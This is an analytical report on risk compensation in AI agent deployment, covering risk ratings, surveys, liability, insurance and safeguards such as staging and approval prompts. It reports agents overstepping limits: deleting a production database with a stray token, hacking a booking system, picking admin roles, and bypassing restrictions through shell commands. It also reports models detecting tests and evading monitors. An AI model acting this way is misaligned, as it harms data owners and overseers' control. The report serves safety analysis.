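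The update effectively predicts risk compensation when it discusses whether a model might quietly do poor work on safety research. Anthropic counts its own limited trust in Claude as one safeguard, since no critical part of its research relies on Claude without human review. It expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable. A safer-looking model would then lead staff to remove one of the protections that had kept the risk low. This is a forecast, and Anthropic could decide to keep reviewing the work.

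### A guide or an aircraft engine?

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) reject the guide comparison in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They object that the comparison makes software sound human and treats AI risk as a matter of trust between two people. They also think it presents the risk as voluntary, as though everyone affected were an adventurer who had chosen to take it. They prefer to compare AI to the engine of a commercial plane, with the public as passengers.

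Mountaineers choose their guide and their climb, whereas people whose records are in a company's database usually have no say in whether an agent can delete those records. A guide roped to a client also shares the danger, and so has a personal reason to turn back.

The objection does not affect the main reasoning, however. An airline with a safer engine might schedule more flights or fly longer routes over the ocean, and could end up with more crashes than before. The engine comparison also makes it easy to forget that somebody sets the route, just as operators set an agent's permissions. The guide comparison at least makes that decision visible. The engine comparison becomes more accurate as a firm comes to depend on its agents. A firm that can't operate without them may find it very hard to take back access, even after learning it granted too much.

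Verma and Tkeshelashvili make a stronger argument that control should rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, because the worst behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review. They also point out that models may recognise tests. In about 29 percent of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

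If test awareness makes a model behave better, its scores overstate its caution, and operators who trust those scores will grant it too many permissions. Anthropic checked for this by suppressing the internal signals linked to test awareness. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful requests, while the effect on deception and power-seeking was limited. Test awareness therefore probably doesn't explain most of the model's good results, though Anthropic did not use this method in its most realistic tests.

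### Advice to early users

To counter the temptation it had described, Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse, and to be cautious about running it unmonitored where it could do significant harm. It added that auto mode substantially reduced the risk but probably would not eliminate it. In the harm identity, this advice is meant to keep L and m low while the model's caution reduces p.

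The model is most useful when it can work alone, so partners who follow the advice give up some of its value. Outside partners used the model on a small scale before the card appeared and reported no serious alignment incidents. That is weak evidence, because severe failures were rare even in Anthropic's much heavier internal use.

### Did later models follow the same pattern?

If the guide comparison holds generally, then caution, use and assessed risk should tend to rise together. As a baseline, a report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic rated the risk from models in use in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The table below compares the main releases from Mythos Preview onwards.

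| Model (2026) | Alignment in Anthropic's tests | Who could use it | Assessed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Best so far | Selected partners | Very low, but higher than before |
| Opus 4.8 (May) | Similar to Mythos Preview | General public | No higher than for Mythos Preview |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview | General public (Fable 5), trusted partners (Mythos 5) | Very low, with new routes to harm |
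| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | Better than Mythos 5 | General public (Fable 5.1), vetted users (Mythos 5.1) | Low |

All three rose together from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but not consistently after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially compared with Opus 4.7. Although anyone could use Opus 4.8, Anthropic did not rate it as riskier than Mythos Preview. The company said this was because Opus 4.8 was less capable and its alignment raised no new concerns.

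Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes it as the most capable model the company had ever trained, but slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. The risk rating stayed at "very low", although the model was a little less cautious, more capable and more widely available. Anthropic noted that general release created new routes to harm, such as interference with research at other AI developers or with decisions in governments. It released Fable 5 widely with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and these safeguards, more than the model's own caution, made the wider release possible.

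Two other models released that summer also fit no simple pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, and reports that it was better at working as an agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5.

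The rating rose to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The immediate cause was a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In all these cases the testers had deliberately turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

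None of these incidents looks like risk compensation, since nobody appears to have loosened the rules out of trust in the model. In the three that Anthropic disclosed, the models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a test environment, which shows that an agent can have wider access than its operator believes. In the Institute's test, staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

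Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the August rating reflected greater uncertainty after these disclosures, though the company believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outline of those arguments on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the Institute's incident when the August report came out. The rise from "very low" to "low" therefore shows that Anthropic had become less sure its models were safe, not that people had given them more freedom.

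Version 5.1 kept the "low" rating in September even though it did better than Mythos 5 on overall alignment and was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. It was also better than Mythos Preview at completing some secret tasks without detection, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A model can therefore become both more likely to follow constraints and harder to monitor.

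These ratings are a crude way to look for risk compensation. Risk could grow considerably while remaining "very low", and the labels are close enough that the summary of the June card said "low" until Anthropic corrected it 16 days after release. Availability is also a poor proxy for permissions, because releasing a model to the public increases the number of actions that agents take even if each operator keeps the same rules.

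A developer can also respond to a more powerful model by restricting it. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos Preview 54.8 percent, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report. The commentary suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or might simply be specialised for internal work. Withholding the model keeps outside operators from giving it too much access, but it doesn't limit what Anthropic's own staff let it do, and the dangers in the April risk update all concerned models working inside the company.

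## Why do firms widen agents' access, and who bears the harm?

Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more freedom partly because it seemed reliable. Surveys suggest that many other firms loosened their rules for AI in 2026, but they contain little evidence about why. Whether wider access does more harm than good depends on how well a firm understands the risk and on who is harmed when an agent fails.

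### What company surveys show

Illumio, a security company, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that 70 percent of them said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49 percent said they could see and audit every action an agent took. On a vaguer question, 84 percent claimed to have visibility into how AI systems used their data.

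Illumio sells software that limits which parts of a network can reach one another, so it benefits when firms worry about agents having too much access. The 70 percent figure is also broad. A firm that lets an agent restart a test server may count the same as one that lets an agent change customer records.

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 56 percent of respondents would accept more cyber risk than a year before. A firm that widened access only because its agents had become safer could have kept its risk at the old level, so the willingness to accept more suggests that these respondents mainly wanted what the agents could do. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, offers a simpler explanation. Firms find it hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but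 that day rarely comes". If he is right, agents have wide access from the start, before anyone has had time to trust them.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, has less at stake, although it sells training in AI oversight. In its poll of more than 3,400 professionals, 36 percent said people approve most AI actions in advance. Another 26 percent said people review some actions afterwards, and 20 percent did not know how their organisation oversaw AI. More than half did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in an emergency.

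Other results suggest restraint. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 77 percent of respondents said their organisation hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Technical specialists favoured supervision more than business leaders did. The survey came from Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. The headline of Riverbed's press release, reprinted in The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), overstated the result by saying that 77 percent "Require Human Approval", when respondents had reported only hesitation. The Riverbed and Illumio figures can both be right, since a firm may drop approval for small jobs and keep it for changes to live systems.

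No official body appears to track the same firms' agent permissions from year to year. Without such records and a measure of how careful each firm's agents are, surveys can't show whether firms grant wider access because their agents have become more careful.

### When wider access is worth the risk

A firm that widens access after its agents improve isn't necessarily making a mistake. Drivers with better brakes may reasonably go a little faster because they prefer the saved time to the extra safety.

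Suppose an agent does routine work worth $50,000 a month to a firm, with an expected loss of $10,000. Letting it also work on live systems would add $15,000 in value but $20,000 in expected losses, so the firm refuses. If a more careful version halves both losses, working on live systems becomes worthwhile.

| Situation | Value of work | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent, routine work | $50,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
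| Careful agent, routine work | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| Careful agent, routine work and live systems | $65,000 | $15,000 | $50,000 |

Expected loss has risen from $10,000 to $15,000, which is a backfire. But the firm is $10,000 a month better off than with the old agent, and $5,000 better off than if it had kept the old permissions. If the firm bears every loss itself and has judged the risk correctly, there is little reason to object to its decision.

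Firms may often judge the risk badly. The research firm EMA surveyed 202 decision-makers at large organisations for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 94 percent were confident that their agents did not have excessive access, but only 33 percent had ensured it. According to the news site TechInformed, 65 percent reported an agent acting outside its intended scope, and 29 percent reported a measurable impact on the organisation. The sample is small and the sponsor has a commercial interest, but the gap between confidence and checking resembles the one in Illumio's survey.

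If the careful agent's expected loss on live systems were $20,000 a month rather than $10,000, the firm in the example would lose $5,000 a month by granting access. The firm might not find out for years, because an expected loss of $20,000 a month could consist of one $2.4 million loss every ten years.

### When customers lose the data

In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It then used a token from an unrelated file to access PocketOS's cloud account and delete the volume that held the company's live data. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*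 (Mallett, 2026). *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), apparently describing the same incident, reports that the company's customers also temporarily lost data.

PocketOS gained whatever time the agent saved its programmers. The rental businesses presumably had no say in what the agent could reach, much as the pedestrians in Peltzman's study had no say in how fast people drove. There is no sign in these accounts that PocketOS had widened access because the agent seemed careful, so the case is evidence about who bears the harm but not about why firms take the risk.

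Suppose that, in the earlier example, the careful agent's work on live systems can also make customers lose data, at an expected cost to them of $15,000 a month on top of the firm's own expected loss of $10,000. The firm compares only its own loss with the $15,000 the work is worth, so it grants access. It gains $5,000 while its customers lose $15,000, so the firm and its customers are together $10,000 worse off. With the old agent, the firm would have refused access because its own loss would have been $20,000. The improvement in the agent therefore led to a harmful decision, even though the firm made no error of judgment.

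Customers could demand a lower price for taking this risk, or move to a supplier that keeps agents away from their data, but only if they know what permissions their current supplier grants its agents. People who have no contract with the supplier have even less protection. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class.

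### How liability and insurance change the choice

If the law makes the firm repay its customers in full, its expected loss from live access rises to $25,000 a month. The work is worth $15,000, so the firm refuses to grant that access.

Insurance can reverse this decision. If an insurer covers all the losses for a fixed premium, giving the agent more access costs the firm nothing, so the firm grants it. An insurer can reduce this moral hazard by making the firm pay part of each loss, or by charging more when the firm connects an agent to live systems. If the premium rose by $25,000 a month, the firm would again face the full cost of its choice.

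The kind of liability also matters. Under strict liability a firm pays for harm even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If a court considers choosing a careful agent and keeping backups sufficient precaution, a firm that does both owes its customers nothing under negligence, however much work it gives the agent. A better agent might make it easier for the firm to prove it acted reasonably. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

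Strict liability gives the firm a reason to weigh the possible harm from every extra task, but only up to the amount it can pay. A start-up with $200,000 can't lose more than that, so its owners may treat a possible loss of $2.4 million as if it were $200,000.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The European Union is closer to strict liability. Its revised product-liability directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, can make the producer of a defective AI system liable without proof of negligence, according to *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* on the website Agent Liability EU. But a working agent with too much access may not count as defective, so the directive may do little about overly broad permissions.

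### What courts and insurers had done by late 2026

Courts have been unwilling to let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline to a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. In a case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. According to the news site PYMNTS, this meant the vendor could be directly liable too. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

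The best-known ruling on agents concerned access rather than damage. Amazon had obtained a court order barring an agent made by the AI company Perplexity from shopping on its site for customers. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted the order, finding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented. The ruling may shield developers from some computer-crime claims, but it did not settle who pays when an agent destroys somebody's data.

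Insurers moved faster than courts. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The exclusion applies to injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators to approve such exclusions. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November they were also spreading to errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes.

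A deleted database is more likely to lead to a claim on a cyber policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their wording, not excluding AI. Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as break-ins, but an agent can do damage with access that the firm deliberately gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate how much live access adds to expected losses. Without a good estimate, they can't charge the right amount for that access, so some moral hazard will probably remain.

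An insurance exclusion leaves a firm to bear its own losses, which should make it more careful if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas reports that most clients haven't checked their cover. A firm that wrongly believes it is insured may take the same risks as an insured one, and its customers may then find that nobody can compensate them. Harbor, a start-up, raised $10 million to fill such gaps. It plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that can see how a firm uses its agents could in principle charge more when the firm gives them wider access.

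### Competition and falling scrutiny

Firms may also widen access because they fear falling behind. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, and 87 percent said that AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that 91 percent of this group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports similar pressure in a study of 3,700 decision-makers, though Trend Micro sells AI security. However, only 26 percent of Vanson Bourne's respondents listed deploying AI as quickly as possible among their highest priorities, while 45 percent listed governance and access controls, which they may have found easier to admit to.

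Competition can lead firms to take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid. Suppose two rivals each earn $100,000 a month and both require people to approve their agents' actions. If one drops approval, it works faster and takes $20,000 of profit from the other, but it also takes on an expected loss of $10,000. It ends up with $110,000 and its rival with $80,000. The rival can win back the lost profit by dropping approval too, which leaves both with $90,000. Both would earn more if both kept approval, but a firm that keeps it alone earns only $80,000. In Trammell's model, such a rivalry lowers the value of doing without the agent, which leads the operator to grant more access.

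The example leaves out that customers may gain from faster or cheaper service. Competition could also encourage firms to be more careful about widening access if customers knew which firms had lost data and avoided them.

The same pressure can weaken safeguards inside an AI developer. Google DeepMind claimed in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six outside reviewers challenged DeepMind's claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

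The reviewers warned of "organisational drift", in which over-reliance on AI weakens a company's defences even if the model has no hidden goals. As people come to trust the model, they check its work less and relax permission gates to save time. A later model may then exploit the weakened defences. This resembles the levee effect, except that the model that does the damage may not be the one people came to trust.

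The reviewers also argued that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change to a system with privileged access. CrowdStrike is the better example, because they defined severe harm partly as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

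These examples support the claim that mistakes with wide access can be disastrous. They don't show that growing trust led either company to relax its rules. The reviewers developed their account of drift through brainstorming, with little help from Google DeepMind, and did not measure whether scrutiny there had fallen.

### Which unsafe systems reach users

Firms usually hold back a system that is visibly unsafe, because developers and users have strong reasons not to deploy one that misbehaves in front of them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made this point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, about AI systems that might try to gain power over people. This is reassuring, but it also means that the unsafe systems to worry about are the ones that behave well enough for somebody to deploy them.

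Suppose a firm tests two agents. One deletes files in the first week, so the firm keeps it in a test environment. The other has a fault that appears once in 10,000 jobs. It passes every test, so the firm connects it to its live systems. The second agent is far safer, yet it will cause all the severe harm. Investigators who looked only at severe incidents would find that the agents involved had good records.

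Severe harm can be concentrated among agents that looked safe even without risk compensation. A firm may apply the same standard for years and never respond to an improvement, yet selecting the agents that pass is enough to produce this pattern. This selection effect also gives firms a reason to be wary of a clean record, particularly if an agent can tell when someone is testing it.

### When weak safety rules backfire

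Rules that require safer AI could change these incentives, but they may fail if they apply to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a firm that adapts it for a particular use. The developer invests in safety first, and the adapter then adds to it. They share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the finished product. Each further unit of safety costs more than the last.

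An example with invented numbers shows how a rule can backfire. Two firms each earn 1 for every unit of final safety, and a firm that adds x units pays x²/2. Adding slightly more safety then costs x per unit, so each firm stops at x = 1, where that cost equals the revenue of 1 per unit. Final safety is 1 + 1 = 2, and each firm makes a profit of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Now a regulator requires the adapter to deliver a product with safety of at least 1.8, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer adds no safety, the adapter must supply all 1.8 units at a cost of 1.62. That still leaves the adapter a profit of 0.18, so it complies. The developer earns 1.8 at no cost, which is more than its previous profit of 1.5, so it stops investing. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.8.

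In this example, a minimum below 1.5 changes nothing because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A minimum between 1.5 and 2 is harmful, and is less than the firms were already delivering. A minimum slightly above 2 raises safety. Rules on both firms can work better. If the developer must reach 1.2 and the finished product 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 units and makes a profit of 1.68. Both earn more than they would without rules, because the rules commit both to investing and each firm's investment also raises the other's revenue.

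In the full model, the firms learn the rules before they negotiate their shares of the revenue, and they can invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules that apply only to adapters can backfire in a wide range of settings, provided that, without the rules, the developer would have invested something in safety and the adapter would have made a profit.

The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. If they can't tell which products are safe, the developer may have no reason to invest in safety even without the rule, in which case the rule can't reduce that investment. The model also treats safety as a single number and assumes that firms obey the rules because the penalties are strict. It was not designed for permissions or tested on data from real firms. A comparable rule for agents might require operators to keep backups and approval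 steps but place no requirements on developers, who could then put less work into making agents cautious. A developer with many customers the rule doesn't cover would have less reason to cut back.

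## How can an agent's better judgment be kept from leading to greater exposure?

A rule that requires backups and approval steps helps only if those measures still work once operators trust their agents. In the harm identity, a more careful agent lowers p, the chance that an action is dangerous. Total harm falls only if this reduction isn't fully offset by combined growth in the number of actions (N), the share of dangerous actions that review misses (m) and the loss from each missed action (L). Different measures limit different terms, and operators can compensate for most of these measures too.

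### Limits on loss

An operator can base permissions on how easily people can reverse an action, regardless of the agent's record. The agent might then edit backed-up files freely but need approval to email a customer, even after a year without a mistake. Such a rule would cause few interruptions, since Anthropic estimates that only about eight actions in 1,000 are irreversible.

Many practitioners already rule out some permissions entirely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 23 percent said they would never let an agent delete files, and 56 percent would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer. The researchers recommend that approval prompts show whether the user can undo an action and how.

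Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. A command that resets a project to its last saved version destroys any unsaved work, but is harmless if there is none. Anthropic now gives auto mode's classifier the project's current state before such a command runs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that sorts tools into categories, such as deleting or spending money, by reading their descriptions. Simulated bans on these categories failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have covered.

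Staging makes more actions reversible. A staging system holds an agent's changes in a separate store until the user accepts them, so the user can still undo a deletion. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists the files that changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong, but only the user can make changes permanent. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

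Ordinary version control protects less than YoloFS's staging, because it tracks only chosen files inside a project and an agent can delete the history. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed, 42 percent involved harm outside the project. Staging can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so YoloFS also asks the user before an agent opens files in sensitive places. However, a user who is tired of prompts may accept a whole session's changes without reading them.

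An operator may want to ban a few actions permanently, however good the agent's record. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denials" for sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and companies can add their own. In the permissions study, "never" rules stopped all 31 of the excessive actions they applied to, whereas participants who had told the agent to ask first approved 133 of 199. Only 16 of the 140 rules were "never" rules, so such bans will probably have to come from developers or employers.

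A ban also has to cover an outcome, not just one way of reaching it. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, a restriction on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands that did the same thing. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

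Users can get past a hard denial by running the command themselves or by leaving auto mode. Running one command by hand is at least a deliberate decision, but leaving auto mode also removes the automatic check from every other action.

Limits on loss can themselves lead to risk compensation. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment, and 55 percent were more willing when safeguards constrained risky actions. If backups cut the average loss to a quarter and the operator responds by giving the agent four times as much work, expected harm is unchanged, and it rises if some of the new work involves systems that the backups don't cover.

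### Limits on volume and reach

Short-lived, task-specific access limits how long an agent can use a system and how much of it the agent can reach. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's live data with a token it found in an unrelated file. It couldn't have done so with a token that had expired or didn't permit deletion. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its international partners recommended short-lived credentials for agents, according to the news site CyberScoop.

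People who tire of renewing access may automate the renewal or ask for a broader role than the task needs. Agents may also request too much access. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

An operator can also cap N directly, for instance by requiring fresh approval once an agent has deleted ten items in an hour. A cap like that could have saved most of Summer Yue's email. But an operator who trusts the agent can raise the cap as easily as remove an approval prompt.

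An operator who widens access should base that decision on evidence from the new setting. Yue could have tried OpenClaw on a copy of her real inbox, which by her account was large enough to trigger compaction. A firm can let an agent work on a live system with its changes staged, and count the mistakes a person would have to reject. To show with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions, the firm needs about 3,000 actions without a failure on the live system, because the same result on a test database would reveal little about how the agent performs on the live one.

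In July 2026 Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), recommended starting with lower-risk uses before expanding agents' autonomy, privileges and scope. The May guidance, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, warns that as agents gain authority, their combined risks become harder to predict and contain. Gradual expansion can still go wrong if each stage without incident merely makes the operator more confident about the next. Operators could therefore set wider permissions to lapse after a few months unless somebody renews them on the basis of new evidence.

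### Better review

If approval prompts appear only for consequential actions, people have more time for each one. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. But the permissions study suggests that fewer prompts may not be enough. One group reviewed all 18 of the agent's actions and approved 40 percent of the excessive ones. Another group reviewed only the 10 actions that an automatic reviewer had referred to them, including every excessive one, and approved 46 percent of those. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the first group had little time to grow tired. Participants may also have wanted some of the extras, such as $12 travel insurance.

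What a prompt shows seems to matter more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless alone. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which it has filled with the raw invoices. The researchers compared four kinds of prompt, with 20 people using each:

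| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Rearranging it may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two prompts could plausibly have been zero. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent rarely errs.

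The better prompt took about twice as long to answer as the short one. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on the better version, instead of 27 on the short one, and would probably stop reading. At eight prompts a day, the better version takes less than five minutes. Detailed prompts are practical mainly for operators who have already cut the number of prompts.

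Reviewers can also trust a clear summary too much. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to trace consequences detected 89 percent of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer who relied on its summaries would have no warning of the other 11 percent.

Operators can also ask people to approve plans. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single actions, perhaps partly because they read plans more closely. Rejecting a plan also prevents every step that would have followed. However, some dangerous actions are never in a plan. At Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site only after an upload to an internal drive had failed. Plan approval therefore protects an operator only if something still checks the steps that depart from the plan.

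Planted test prompts could counter the tendency to miss rare dangers. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a firm could plant a harmless imitation in every 200, so reviewers would see an apparent danger about 50 times as often. The software would have to ensure that approving an imitation did nothing, as in Anthropic's tester experiment. That experiment showed that planted prompts can measure attention, but it did not show whether they improve it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed more hidden faults after learning what they had missed, which is a reason to tell reviewers their results.

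A firm can also use planted prompts to make its own estimate of m. If its reviewers refuse 14 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 9 and 22 percent. A high score could lead to compensation, though, if managers took it as a reason to connect the agent to more systems. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted prompts.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, but they tested neither. Their data give some reason to rotate people rather than agents. Among reviewers who handled several agents, approval rates rose by 9 to 10 percentage points for each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, so a different agent probably wouldn't restore a reviewer's attention. The comparison was small, and a new reviewer may know less about the project. Long runs of approvals are also weak evidence of carelessness when an agent is good. If 99 percent of its changes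 deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has a 60 percent chance of approving 50 in a row.

### Exposure reports and near misses

Operators usually hear how safe an agent is per action or per test. An exposure report would add how much severe harm occurs in a month. The figures in this example are invented:

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Severe incidents per 10,000 actions | 2 | 0.5 |
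| Severe incidents in the month | 2 | 3 |
| Average loss per incident | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $60,000 |

The agent became four times safer per action, but the monthly loss rose sixfold. A manager who saw only the rate per action might widen access further. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval has a similar gap, because it gives harm only as a share of flagged sessions.

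Most operators have too few severe incidents to learn much from their own monthly totals. A firm that has none in a year can only conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that its true average is below about three a year. Developers could pool figures from many customers, and firms could count near misses, which happen more often.

Anthropic has disclosed three near misses that show what a careful agent may still attempt: the public report, the administrative role, and the mass shutdown of processes. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate auto mode's success, and they include nothing the classifier missed. An operator could take them as proof that the check works and give the agent more freedom. Monthly counts of the actions the classifier blocked, and of the harmful actions that it missed and people discovered later, would be harder to misread. Firms may be reluctant to publish such counts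 if they fear liability.

### Less visible protection

Hedlund's first condition for risk compensation is that people notice the safety measure. Drivers can't feel an energy-absorbing steering column until they crash, so it gives them little reason to drive faster. Similarly, a developer could add snapshots in the background without advertising them, and operators might not take more risk. The Oslo taxi drivers responded less to airbags than to brakes, which fits this idea, although airbags also differ from brakes because they reduce injuries instead of preventing crashes.

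Hiding an agent's reliability is more troubling, because operators need that information to choose between agents, and withholding it could increase harm. Suppose 100 operators each suffer 10 units of harm a year, and a new version would halve this. If the developer announces the improvement, all of them upgrade but offset half of the gain by widening permissions, which leaves 750 units in total. If the developer hides it, nobody compensates, but perhaps only 40 upgrade, which leaves 800 units. In this example, secrecy leads to less harm than disclosure only if more than half of the operators upgrade without being told about the improvement.

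Secrecy would also be hard to maintain, because operators notice when months pass without trouble. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes automation bias as over-trusting a system that has been reliable in the past. Operators who rely on their own experience may overestimate an agent more than those with accurate figures.

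Hiding an agent's reliability may also conflict with the EU's AI Act, which sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

Developers can report results honestly without encouraging misplaced trust by stating where each result applies. For example, a developer might report that an agent damaged project files once in 20,000 actions and that nobody has tested it on live databases. An operator could use this report to justify trusting the agent with files, but not connecting it to a live database.

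### When strict limits lead people to switch off checks

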